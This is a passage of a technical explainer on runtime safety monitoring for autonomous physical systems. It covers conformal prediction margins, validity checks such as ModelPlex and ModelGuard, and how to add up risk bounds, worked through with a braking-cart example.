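During a flight, the monitor uses a linear formula to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from the last three readings. It then compares the prediction's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one, and raises an alarm if the prediction is too close to the unsafe examples.

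Conformal prediction sets the threshold for what counts as too close. The team scores each of the 50 unsafe examples against the other 49 and the safe ones. If the monitor is allowed to miss 10% of violations, the threshold is the 46th smallest of these scores, since 51 × 0.9 is 45.9. With 50 examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2% of the flights that become unsafe. If one flight in 100 becomes unsafe, about one in 5,000 does so without a timely warning.

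Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten sets of training data and tested each monitor on 500 simulated flights. They plot the miss rates and false alarms but don't give the numbers. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and most safe flights triggered no alarms over a wide range of miss-rate limits. Monitors without the prediction step performed worse. Only a monitor that used the known acceleration limit directly did better, but engineers can't build one if, for example, checking the acceleration limit takes a long structural analysis.

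The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is like a random draw from the simulated ones. If its true characteristics lie outside the simulated range, the guarantee does not apply. People need about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so a guaranteed warning does not ensure that the pilot can still prevent the violation.

### Guarantees when conditions change

Exchangeability fails as soon as conditions change, for instance when somebody moves the cart to a wet floor or updates its primary controller. The monitor can also cause this failure if engineers collected the calibration data without it, because its interventions lead the system to different states. Two variants of conformal prediction handle such changes, but each involves a trade-off.

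Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited change in the error distribution. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most ε, the probability that the margin is large enough falls by at most ε. To get 90% under the new conditions, engineers therefore aim for 90% + ε on the calibration data. With ε = 8%, they need 98%, which takes at least 49 calibration cases instead of 9. With ε = 9.9%, they need at least 999 cases, and with ε = 10% no amount of data is enough. Engineers have to choose ε and know beforehand that the change will stay within it.

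Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change, but it needs to find out after each prediction whether the margin was large enough. It replaces the fixed α with a value αₜ that it updates at every step:

> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the method adapts. Lin and colleagues use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next margin larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one miss. If αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no miss is possible until αₜ has recovered.

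The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If αₜ starts at 0.1, it cannot fall below −0.005, so the number of misses in T steps can exceed T/10 by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. The miss rate is therefore at most 10.2% over 10,000 steps, but it can be as high as 20.5% over 200 steps.

The guarantee also permits more than twenty misses in a row once the method has collected a few hundred scores. At ten decisions per second, the margin could be too small for over two seconds. At 10 m/s, the cart travels more than 20 m in that time, although it needs only 12.5 m to stop. Even a method that used an infinite margin nine times out of ten and a useless one the tenth time would satisfy the same long-run guarantee.

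| Version | What has to be true | Promise for α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases | The margin is large enough with at least 90% probability, averaged over cases |
| Robust | The error distribution has changed by at most ε, which must be below 10% | The same as for the standard version |
| Adaptive | The monitor learns the true outcome after each prediction | The margin is large enough in about 90% of steps in the long run, with no promise for any single step |

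### A monitor for unfamiliar conditions

Lin and colleagues compared all three versions in their collision monitor. The monitor predicts violations directly instead of raising the alarm for every unfamiliar input, because unfamiliar conditions are often harmless. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five. The monitor then finds the smallest distance to any obstacle along the predicted path, subtracts the required distance and the conformal margin, and raises the alarm if the result is negative.

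Larger margins cause more false alarms, so the full system also retrains its predictor. It stores cases with large errors, groups similar ones and trains an additional network for each group. During operation, it picks the network that best fits the current conditions. It keeps the original network because retraining improved predictions at the corners of the corridor but made them worse on the straight sections.

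One test used the small car in the corridor. Its controller normally receives 21 distance readings from a laser scanner, and the researchers removed five of them or added strong noise. The other test used a race car whose controller had trained with one other car on the track and now faced five. Each cell in the table gives the share of violations the monitor missed, then the share of its alarms that were false.

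| Method | Five readings missing | Noisy readings | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 52%, 0% | 21%, 3% | 18%, 29% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 44%, 15% | 10%, 21% | 10%, 33% |
| Robust conformal prediction | 55%, 13% | 37%, 13% | 23%, 29% |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 44%, 8% | 4%, 39% | 3%, 46% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 6%, 24% | 2%, 21% | 2%, 41% |

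The full system missed few violations and raised the alarm almost five steps ahead on average, close to the maximum. But two in five of its alarms on the race track were false. Retraining helps only after the monitor has collected data under the new conditions, so the results in the last row do not apply when the monitor first encounters those conditions.

With five readings missing, the adaptive version without retraining missed 44% of violations, although its margins were large enough about as often as guaranteed. The guarantee limits how often the margin is too small over the whole drive, but violations are only a small part of the drive, and the predictor can make most of its large errors during violations. Lin and colleagues also prove that if the monitor never raises an alarm, the average probability of being safe is at least 90% in the long run, which still allows a violation in one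 time step out of ten.

As expected, the standard version lost its guarantee under changed conditions. Its margin was large enough in only 72% of cases with the noisiest readings and 64% with five other cars. The robust version can give a 90% guarantee only if the distance between the old and new error distributions is below 0.1, but the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.45. The estimate was 0.14 even under supposedly familiar conditions.

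However, this does not explain why the robust version's margin was large enough in only 36% to 52% of cases, far less often than the standard version's. Given the same calibration errors, the robust margin should be at least as large as the standard one, so it should be large enough in at least as many cases under any shift. Something else probably went wrong, so these results are weak evidence against the robust method.

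Unlike real monitors, this one also always received the exact positions of the car and the obstacles. Missing or noisy readings affected only the car's controller.

### A learned filter with an adaptive threshold

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a neural network monitor. The network uses camera images to estimate a safety value for each proposed action, which expresses how close the car would come to an obstacle if it did its best to avoid one afterwards. The fallback controller takes the actions with the safest estimated values. No one has verified either the network or the fallback.

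A simpler filter switches to the fallback when the safety value falls below a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues adjust the threshold during the drive. After each step, the filter uses the new image to re-estimate how safe the last action was. If the original estimate was too high, the threshold rises and the fallback takes over sooner. After a series of accurate estimates, the threshold falls again.

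In the long run, the primary controller's actions lead to a safety value below the chosen minimum in at most a share α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". The guarantee applies to the network's safety estimates, not to the real distance to obstacles. If the network overestimates the safety of two consecutive states by the same amount, the comparison may reveal no error until the car is close to an obstacle.

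The limit also counts the steps in which the fallback was in control. In one experiment with α = 20%, the fallback controlled 42% of all steps. The theorem would then allow the value to be too low after about 35% of the primary controller's actions, although the paper gives the limit for these as 20%.

In simulations of a simple car that only steers, the adaptive filter reduced the number of unsafe steps in all four scenarios. With random disturbances to both speed and steering, the car averaged 2.4 unsafe steps in a run of about 600 with the adaptive filter, 3.4 with the fixed threshold and 17.8 without a filter. The car reached its goal every time. The table shows averages over 25 runs of a harder task, which had movable obstacles and lasted 1,000 steps per run.

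| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 50% | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, α = 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter with α = 10% had about one-seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and used the fallback only slightly more. But any filter made the car far less useful: it reached about one goal per run, compared with six without one. The guarantee explains little of the improvement in safety. With α = 50%, the guarantee would have allowed around 500 unsafe steps, but the car had 54.

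A step counts as unsafe in these experiments when the network's own safety value is too low, so the results do not measure how many real dangers the filter missed or how many of its interventions were unnecessary. Measuring either would require comparing the filter's decisions with collisions in the simulator.

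## Checking that the model and its assumptions still hold

Proofs and statistical bounds apply only under certain conditions, which can change while the system is running. The cart's brakes may weaken, or the cart may enter a warehouse that looks nothing like the one in the calibration runs. A validity check may reveal such a change. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) note that safety depends on an accurate model of the physical environment even when the controller's machine code is verified, and they use monitors to check the model at runtime.

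### What a monitor can check

A monitor can check how the system moves, what its components receive, what they produce, and whether its sensors and clocks work.

| Check | Example for the cart | A problem that passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Motion against the model | Full braking for 0.1 s lowers the speed by at least 0.4 m/s | Weak brakes, as long as nobody brakes hard |
| Inputs against the conditions a component was built for | The camera image resembles the images the network trained on | A wet floor that looks dry |
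| Outputs against plausible values | The estimated distance to the obstacle does not jump | An estimate that is always 3 m too long |
| Sensors and timing | The distance reading changes while the cart moves, and a decision arrives every 0.1 s | A sensor error that grows slowly |

Output checks are often simple. At 10 m/s, the cart gets about 1 m closer to the obstacle between two decisions. If a network's distance estimate jumps from 20 m to 26 m in that time, at least one of the two estimates is wrong by 3.5 m or more. The monitor can raise the alarm without identifying which estimate is wrong.

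### What a pass and an alarm establish

If a check passes, the measurements are compatible with the assumption, but the assumption may still be false. If the check allows for every sensor error within known limits, an alarm means that the assumption was false at least once or that a sensor's error exceeded those limits. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the system may still be safe.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with an underwater vehicle that must follow a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. They verified a model of the vehicle with reachability analysis, but the result depends on several assumptions, including that the vehicle responds to commands roughly as modelled and that its neural network estimates the distance to the pipeline within a fixed error.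 A strong current could break the first assumption, and dust in the water could break the second.

Some assumptions matter only in certain situations. If the vehicle has not detected an obstacle, its controller does not use the estimated obstacle distance, so an error in that estimate is harmless, but a missed obstacle matters a lot. Once the detector reports an obstacle, the monitor has to consider false detections instead. Ruchkin and colleagues explain this correctly in their text, but their printed formula swaps the two cases. A monitor built from the formula would ignore missed obstacles when the detector reports no obstacle.

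These assumptions are also hard to check because they concern the vehicle's true distances, and its only estimates of them come from the sonar and networks whose accuracy is in question. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore want each monitor to estimate the probability that its assumption holds. If engineers have identified every relevant assumption, the probability that all of them hold is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) develops ways to combine the separate estimates into one.

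### ModelPlex's test of the physics

ModelPlex derives its test of the physics the same way it derives its test of the controller's decisions. The physics test checks whether the verified model allows the change from one reading to the next.

Suppose the cart brakes fully and has exact sensors. Let v be its speed at one reading, v⁺ its speed at the next, and t the time between them in seconds. As long as the cart is moving, the test includes the conditions

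> v⁺ ≤ v − 4t and t ≤ 0.1

A cart moving at 10 m/s must have slowed to 9.6 m/s or less after a tenth of a second. On the wet floor it slows only to 9.7 m/s, so it fails the test. A late decision also fails, because the model sets a maximum time between decisions.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the safety proof applies to the real system when the test passes. If the property used in the induction held at the previous reading and the test passes, the property still holds at the current reading, because the model could have made the same step. A system that starts with this property and passes every test has therefore been safe at every reading so far, and it will stay safe as long as its behaviour fits the model.

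The theorem does not guarantee that the next step will fit the model. It covers the time between readings only if engineers can put a limit on how far the real physics may depart from the model in that time.

An alarm can be harmless, as an example from Platzer shows. He proves that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height, and to keep the proof simple he assumes that it loses no energy when it bounces. The test of the physics then includes the equation

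> 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

where x is the height, v the velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. A ball dropped from 1 m hits the ground at 4.4 m/s, and the equation requires it to leave the ground at the same speed. A real ball might leave at 3.5 m/s, so it fails the test at the first bounce. But it then rises only 0.62 m, so the safety property still holds. The alarm reveals an unrealistic model, and the ball is in no danger of rising too high.

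Mitsch and Platzer used simulations with random disturbances to measure how often such tests are right. With exact sensors, the tests classified every step correctly. With sensor errors, 94% of the steps that passed the water tank test really fitted the model, and 93% of the steps that fitted the model passed. For a train controller, the figures were 100% and 98%.

### ModelGuard: searching for an explanation

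ModelPlex needs equations that a theorem prover can handle, but some environment models are neural networks trained on recorded motion. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) treats the model as a black box and assumes that its parameters have unknown values within a known range. It tests whether any values in that range would bring the model's prediction within a chosen error of the observations.

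It does this by trying values at random. As soon as one of them fits, the search ends, and the observations are certainly consistent with the model. If a value does not fit, ModelGuard can rule out its neighbours too. This requires a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the prediction can change when the parameters change. If the prediction misses by more than the allowed error, all values closer than

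> (size of the miss − allowed error)/L

must also fail.

Suppose the cart's unknown parameter is its braking strength, which the model allows to range from 4 to 8 m/s². The cart brakes for one second and slows from 10 to 7 m/s. The prediction has to be right to within 0.2 m/s. Each additional 1 m/s² of braking lowers the predicted speed by 1 m/s, so L is 1.

- ModelGuard first tries 5 m/s². The model predicts a speed of 5 m/s, which is 2 m/s too low. This rules out every value within 1.8 of the first one, so everything from 4 to 6.8 m/s², or 70% of the range.
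- It then tries 7 m/s². The prediction is 4 m/s too low, which rules out everything within 3.8. No allowed value is left, so the model cannot explain the observation.

Most models have several parameters, and working out exactly how the excluded regions overlap takes too long. ModelGuard therefore calculates a lower limit on the share of the parameter range that is excluded, with a chosen probability that this limit is too high. Carpenter and colleagues call the share the confidence in the alarm. A confidence of 90% means that ModelGuard has excluded 90% of the parameter range, and the true value could still be in the rest. It does not mean that the model is wrong with 90% probability.

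The team tried the method on three systems, with a neural network as the model in each:

| System | Recordings | Consistent with the model | Average confidence for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car on a steep hill | 40 | 20 | over 90% |
| Simulated underwater vehicle | 36 | 21 | over 80% |
| Real model race car | 88 | 55 | about 60% |

Of the 36 underwater recordings, 18 came from a vehicle with a damaged fin. Since 21 recordings fitted the model and only 18 came from an undamaged vehicle, at least three recordings with damage must have fitted it too. Those results were correct, because the model can produce such data. But if ModelGuard had been used to detect damaged fins, it would have missed at least three cases.

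ModelGuard also does not supply a safety proof for the model, so a pass establishes less than it does in ModelPlex.

In all three systems, ModelGuard could confirm a consistent recording in less than half a second, but reaching high confidence that a recording was inconsistent took too long for use during operation, because each trial rules out so few parameter values. The race car's model, for example, has three parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 64. If a prediction misses by 0.5 more than allowed, which is a lot on the model's scale from −1 to 1, the trial rules out a cube of parameter values with sides of only 0.016. Covering the whole parameter range would take about 12 million such cubes even if none overlapped. At 10.6 microseconds per trial, that is more than two minutes.

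Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating a recording as suspicious if ModelGuard does not quickly find an explanation for it. They applied this to recordings of four drives by the race car, two of which ended with the car hitting a wall. A monitor that raised the alarm when more than two-thirds of the preceding second was inconsistent would have given three seconds' warning of a crash. This is encouraging, but nobody ran the monitor during the drives, and four drives are too few to estimate how often it would miss a crash or raise a false alarm.

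### The cart on a wet floor

Three seconds would be enough for the cart, but on a wet floor its monitor can't detect the problem until it is too late.

Suppose the cart has the inexact sensors from the section on partial observation, with errors of up to 0.5 m in distance and 0.3 m/s in speed. The sensors show 15.3 m and 10 m/s, which is just enough for the monitor to allow full acceleration. In the worst case, the cart is actually 14.8 m from the obstacle and moving at 10.3 m/s. After a tenth of a second of acceleration, it is 13.8 m away at 10.5 m/s, and the monitor applies the brakes. The cart would stop just in front of the obstacle on a dry floor, but with only 3 m/s² of braking it hits the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s.

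The monitor can look for the fault by comparing the speed reading at the start of braking with each later one. After t seconds, the speed should have dropped by at least 4t, but it has really dropped by 3t. Sensor errors can change the measured drop by up to 0.6 m/s in either direction. The monitor may therefore raise the alarm only if the measured drop is below 4t − 0.6, and the measured drop can be as large as 3t + 0.6. The alarm is certain only if

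> 3t + 0.6 < 4t − 0.6

which means that t is greater than 1.2. With ten readings per second, this takes 1.3 s. The cart then has 2.7 m left and needs 7.3 m to stop. If both readings happen to be exact, the alarm comes after 0.7 s, when the cart has 7.2 m left and needs 11.8 m.

Even an instant alarm would not have helped. When braking began, the cart was 13.8 m from the obstacle and needed 18.4 m to stop on the wet floor. The alarm also could not have changed what the cart did, because the fallback is full braking, which had already begun.

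The difference between Mitsch and Platzer's two recovery theorems explains this outcome. If the controller makes a bad decision, the monitor can discard it before it has any physical effect, so the fallback keeps the system safe. When the physics departs from the model, the effect has already happened by the time anyone can measure it. The second theorem therefore guarantees recovery only if the fallback acts from the last state before the departure and the physics follows the model from then on. The cart on the wet floor meets neither condition. In their original paper, Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model, in which case the fallback is only a best effort.

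One remedy is to assume the weaker braking from the start. With 3 m/s² in the formula, the monitor would allow full acceleration only when the measured distance is at least 19.9 m, instead of 15.3 m. The cart would then be safe on both floors but slower on the dry one.

Another option is to test the brakes early, while the cart can still stop if they are weak. But passing the test may show less than engineers expect. If the cart brakes for 1.3 s without an alarm, its measured speed has dropped by at least 4.6 m/s, so its true speed has dropped by at least 4.0 m/s. This shows only that the brakes can slow the cart at about 3.1 m/s². A monitor that used this figure would still need a measured distance of 19.5 m, hardly less than without the test. With a speedometer ten times as accurate, passing the same test would show that the brakes can reach 3.9 m/s².

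Engineers could also require a measured drop of at least 4t + 0.6. A pass would then prove that the brakes reached 4 m/s² during the test, but a cart whose brakes reach exactly 4 m/s² would almost always fail. Either way, the result applies only to the floor where the test took place, so it does not rule out a puddle closer to the obstacle.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Checking the inputs could in principle give an earlier warning, because a camera may show the water before anyone brakes. Detectors for this purpose usually measure how closely an input resembles the training data and raise an alarm if the resemblance is too weak. The assumption is that a learned component becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

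Lin and colleagues tested this assumption on a standard control problem, in which a small neural network balances a pole on a moving platform. They counted the system as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the platform within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. They trained the network under one set of conditions, then changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting.

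In many settings, the motion became very unlikely compared with the training data, but the network still kept the pole upright. Changing the pole's mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity and certain pole lengths made the network perform worse. An alarm for unfamiliar motion would therefore have stopped the system in many conditions it could handle.

Familiar inputs can be dangerous too. On the wet floor, the cart's speed and distance readings are all ordinary, but its speed responds differently to the brakes. A detector that examines each reading separately can't detect this change.

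False alarms also add up quickly when a detector checks every input. If it wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images and the camera supplies ten per second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. To average one false alarm in an eight-hour day, it would have to wrongly reject only about 0.00035% of them.

Engineers can set the false alarm rate by calibrating on familiar data, for example with conformal prediction. They can't set the miss rate this way, because they have no data from conditions nobody anticipated.

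Even a detector designed with full knowledge of the new conditions has limits. The inequality that Wan and colleagues proved for two states also applies to two sets of conditions. If δ is the total variation distance between the inputs under familiar and new conditions, then

> false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose a wet floor changes the camera images so little that δ is 0.3. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5% then misses the wet floor in at least 65% of images, however good its neural network is. Combining several images can help, but the cart keeps moving while the camera collects them.

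Detection is harder in practice because the designers do not know the new conditions. A detector has to accept most familiar inputs, and it will also accept anything else that looks like one of them. For example, if a distance sensor freezes at 20 m, each reading looks familiar on its own.

### Frozen sensors and late decisions

A monitor can easily detect a frozen distance sensor by comparing it with the speedometer. If the speedometer shows 10 m/s, the cart is moving at at least 9.7 m/s, so it covers at least 1.9 m in 0.2 s. The distance sensor's errors can hide a change of at most 1 m, so the monitor can detect with certainty that something is wrong after two decisions.

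Whether this is soon enough depends on where the sensor froze. If it froze at 20 m, the cart is at least 17.4 m from the obstacle when the alarm comes. Even if the cart has accelerated the whole time, it needs only 14.3 m to stop on a dry floor. If the sensor froze at 16 m and the monitor uses only the latest readings, the cart may be just 13.4 m away at the same speed and would then hit the obstacle.

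The comparison shows that the two sensors disagree, but not which one is faulty. That is enough for the cart, because it can brake fully without either sensor.

Timing needs a separate check because a monitor that is running late can't report its own delay in time. A simple independent timer can apply the brakes if no decision arrives within 0.1 s, so the cart never accelerates for longer than the stopping formula allows.

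### After the alarm

An alarm that comes too late for one trip can still make the next one safer. Suppose the cart survives 1.3 s of weak braking, perhaps because the obstacle was further away, and the speedometer shows a drop of 3.9 m/s. The true drop was at least 3.3 m/s, so the brakes achieved a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s². Engineers can put this figure into the stopping formula, which raises the measured distance required for full acceleration to 23.6 m. The new limit is valid only if the floor gets no more slippery.

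The alarm also affects the documents used to justify letting the system operate. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each claim in a system's safety argument to the monitors that check its assumptions. The paper's example is a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility. If a monitor detects that an assumption about the robot's sensor data or control loop no longer holds, the software reopens the matching claim and attaches the monitor's log. A second type of monitor tracks a confidence score for each claim and reopens it if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

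Engineers then decide whether to renew the evidence with a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, considering the cost of each and how critical the claim is. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the part of this process that happens before the robot starts work.

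## Combining guarantees of different strength

A cart that estimates distances from camera images needs several guarantees. Nobody can prove how accurate its neural network is, but its braking follows simple physics. Engineers therefore usually find a statistical bound on the errors of the sensors and networks, and prove that the cart is safe as long as the errors stay within that bound. They also check during operation whether the assumptions behind the bound and the proof still hold.

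### The usual division

Suppose calibration runs show that the network's distance estimates stay within 0.8 m of the true distance for a whole run with 99% probability. The proof can then treat the network as a sensor with an error of up to 0.8 m. At 10 m/s, the monitor allows full acceleration only if the estimated distance is at least 14.8 m. The cart then avoids the obstacle in at least 99% of runs, as long as the brakes reach 4 m/s² and the new runs resemble the calibration runs. Validity checks can look for violations of both conditions, for example by measuring the braking and flagging unfamiliar images.

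*New preprint*, an announcement by the Safe Autonomous Systems laboratory at the University of Florida, describes a 2025 method that combines conformal prediction for the perception network with reachability analysis for the motion and control. The error bound depends on the state, so the margin can be much smaller where the network is more accurate. If the cart's network is wrong by up to 3 m at a distance of 50 m but only by 0.3 m at 15 m, a single bound would require 3 m of margin everywhere. However, using several bounds can increase the chance that at least one fails. If the cart passes through five distance ranges, each with its own 99% bound, the probability that all five hold may be only 95%.

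Zheng and colleagues suggest including such bounds, and the conditions under which they apply, in the interface between the network and the rest of the system. When those conditions don't hold, the network's software should report "unknown" instead of presenting its best guess as fact.

The fallback needs particular care because it has to work when the network fails. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) computes a new fallback plan at every step. The plan reaches a safe region within a fixed time despite any disturbance and any perception error in an assumed range. The controller for that region uses only measurements that remain available after a perception fault. A monitor calibrated with conformal prediction raises an alarm when perception errors leave the assumed range. The system then follows the plan it computed before the alarm, since a new plan would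 start from an estimate that may be wrong.

### Adding up the risks

Wan and colleagues prove a limit on the total risk of such a combination. The probability that the system violates its safety property at any time during a run is at most

> Γ + Σε + η

The three terms stand for different failures:

- Γ (capital gamma) is a limit on the probability that the true state is ever outside the set of possible states that the monitor tracks. For the cart with the camera, it is 1%.
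- ε (epsilon) is a limit on the probability that, in one decision, the monitor admits an action that is not viable in all of those possible states. Σε is the sum of these limits over the whole run.
- η (eta) is a limit on the probability that the design-time proof does not cover the run, for example because the brakes fail completely.

If none of these failures happens, the true state is always among the states the monitor considers. Every action the monitor admits is viable in all of those states, including the true one, so the design-time proof guarantees safety. A violation therefore requires at least one failure, so its probability is at most the sum of the failures' separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

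Engineers can make ε zero by using a deterministic admission rule that they have proved correct, such as the cart's stopping formula. Given the range of possible distances and speeds, the formula admits only accelerations that are safe at the shortest distance and the highest speed. Γ already covers the risk that this range is wrong. A monitor that tests an action in a few hundred random simulations has an ε above zero because it may miss a future that ends in a crash.

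Wan and colleagues require the rule that admits actions to enforce viability in every possible state, for example by checking that one set lies inside another. A deterministic rule does not necessarily do this, since a neural network that scores actions may give an unsafe action the same score every time and admit it every time.

The difference is large over a whole run. Suppose the cart's probability of causing a collision must be at most 0.1% per hour, and that Γ is 0.05% and η is 0.03% over an hour. With a proven rule, the total is 0.08%, which is within the limit. If the monitor instead uses a statistical test that goes wrong once in a million decisions, ten decisions a second add up to another 3.6% over the hour, which is 36 times the limit.

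η may be the hardest term to establish. Engineers can include the probability that the cart meets a wet patch if they know it, but if nobody thought of wet floors, both η and the sum are too small. The validity check has no term of its own, but it can reduce η if it triggers the fallback while there is still time to recover. In the wet-floor example, it was already too late for the cart to recover.

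### A limit per hour or per decision

Ten decisions a second is 36,000 an hour. If engineers divide a limit of 10⁻³ per hour evenly among them, each decision may go wrong with a probability of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

Whether the cart can meet the hourly limit without losing too much track depends on how its designers know the error distribution. Suppose the distance sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. An error range of ±0.39 m covers 95% of readings, so about 1,800 readings an hour fall outside it. Widening the range to ±1.11 m reduces the probability of an error outside it to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per reading. The cart then meets the hourly limit but loses another 0.7 m of track.

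This calculation relies on a part of the normal distribution that nobody has observed. If engineers use conformal prediction instead, they need at least 36 million calibration cases to bound each decision separately. They need only 999 runs for the same limit of 10⁻³ if they give each hour-long run a single score, such as its largest error.

A whole-run bound can also be much tighter than a sum of per-decision bounds, because errors often persist. Suppose someone mounts the sensor badly in one run out of a thousand, and every reading in that run is too high. The probability that the monitor relies on a bad reading at some point in a run is 0.1%. But each of the run's 36,000 decisions has the same 0.1% chance of relying on a bad reading, and adding these chances gives 36, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

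Wan and colleagues allow either a per-decision or a whole-run bound for the state estimate. The per-decision bound must hold given everything the monitor has already observed. The whole-run bound only requires that, with probability at least 1 − Γ, the tracked set contains the true state at every decision. It remains valid if someone looks at the data during the run and stops it early.

Validity checks can use whole-run bounds too. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a barrier function, such as one that a neural network has learned, behaves as assumed. The method uses an e-process, a running score of the evidence against that assumption. If the function does behave as assumed, the probability of a false alarm over the whole episode stays below a chosen limit, whenever the episode ends.

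A score of this kind could check the assumption that each of the cart's position predictions has at most a 1% chance of missing by more than its margin, whatever happened before. The score starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 1.99, and each success multiplies it by 0.99. If the assumption is true, the score does not grow on average, since even at a miss rate of exactly 1% the average multiplier is 0.01 × 1.99 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 1. The probability that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the entire run.

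But such a monitor can react slowly. At the start of the run, five misses in a row raise the alarm. After 1,000 successes, the score is so low that it takes 19 misses in a row, or 1.9 seconds, to raise the alarm. At 10 m/s, the cart covers 19 m in that time, more than the 12.5 m it needs to stop. Restarting the score regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

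### Does the bound survive an update?

The risk sum, like the proofs for Simplex, does not depend on the primary controller, so engineers can replace that controller even during a run.

This holds only if Γ is valid for every primary controller. Γ is valid for all of them if it comes from fixed limits on the sensor errors, because those limits do not depend on the controller. A conformal bound may not be valid for a new controller, because the new controller can change the errors. For example, if it takes corners faster, the camera images blur and the 0.8 m bound may fail, so the calibration has to be repeated.

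The usual division can therefore lose one of the main advantages of the monitor architecture. Wan and colleagues say that bounds calibrated on one combination of controller and system do not by themselves cover other controllers. To keep the advantage, engineers can look for bounds that depend only on sensor noise, but these are harder to get for neural networks than for simple sensors.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) raises a related problem for controllers that learn during the run, describing exchangeability as a strong assumption for the time series it studies. Its online controller starts with an inaccurate model and a wide error range, then narrows the range as it collects data. The paper illustrates this with only one trial per setting, too few to show how often the range fails.

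### Choosing among proposals

If the planner may keep trying after a rejection, the chance of an error per decision can exceed the limit on the error per proposal. As the first section explained, with a 5% error rate the chance of admitting at least one non-viable action is 0.40 after ten proposals and 0.92 after fifty. A drone faces this problem if all fifty corridors in front of it are blocked and the monitor tests each corridor with a separate noisy reading.

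These figures assume that the test errors are independent. If all the readings share one error, ten blocked corridors pass or fail together, and the risk stays at 5%. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the risks add up to 50% for ten proposals and 100% for twenty.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a whole list of actions before the planner chooses one, which takes only one calculation for the cart. If the cart is exactly 13.7 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, the stopping formula allows every acceleration up to 0.78 m/s². The planner can propose a thousand values and use any within that limit. With inexact sensors, an error in the state estimate can make the whole list wrong, but Γ already covers that single event.

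To keep the probability that the list contains any blocked corridor at or below 5%, the drone's monitor can limit the error probability for each of the fifty corridors to 0.1%. With normally distributed noise, this raises the required margin from 1.64 to 3.09 standard deviations, so the monitor rejects more corridors that are actually free.

Certifying a set is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible primary controller. Whenever the list contains a non-viable action, a controller that knows the true state could pick it. The worst-case probability of executing a non-viable proposal therefore equals the probability that the list contains one. Wan and colleagues do not claim that certification is necessary for safety, because a non-viable action only lacks a guarantee and may be harmless.

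Many older designs already meet this requirement when the monitor observes the exact state and the model is correct. Examples include shields and monitors that use control barrier functions, both of which compute a set of allowed actions. Problems arise when designers add a shortcut. For example, if a monitor skips its test whenever the primary controller reports high confidence, a controller that always reports high confidence can take any action. The monitor can safely use the controller's suggestions if it uses them only to shorten a list of actions it has already certified.

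The theorem covers one monitor that controls the only route to the actuators. If separate monitors check the steering and the brakes, each may allow a command that is safe only in combination with certain commands allowed by the other, so engineers have to work out the combined risk separately.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

The risk sum uses probabilities that engineers fix in advance. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* instead updates the probabilities during the run. It combines the estimates of separate monitors, one for each assumption behind the proof. Engineers calibrate each monitor on recorded data so that, for example, an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor reports 80%.

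The simplest way to combine two estimates is to multiply them. If one assumption holds with 90% probability and the other with 80%, the combined confidence is 72%. A weighted average is less suitable because, if one monitor reports 100% and the other 0%, equal weights give 50% even though one of the required assumptions is certainly false. Other methods learn from recordings how the monitors' reports are related. These methods can work better, but they require the teams that build the monitors to collect data together.

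The researchers tested the idea on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. In one, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, and one of its fins got stuck in a third of the runs. Each system had two monitors. One estimated whether the state, and for the car also the sensor noise, lay in the region the proof covered. The other used ModelGuard to check whether the motion fitted the model.

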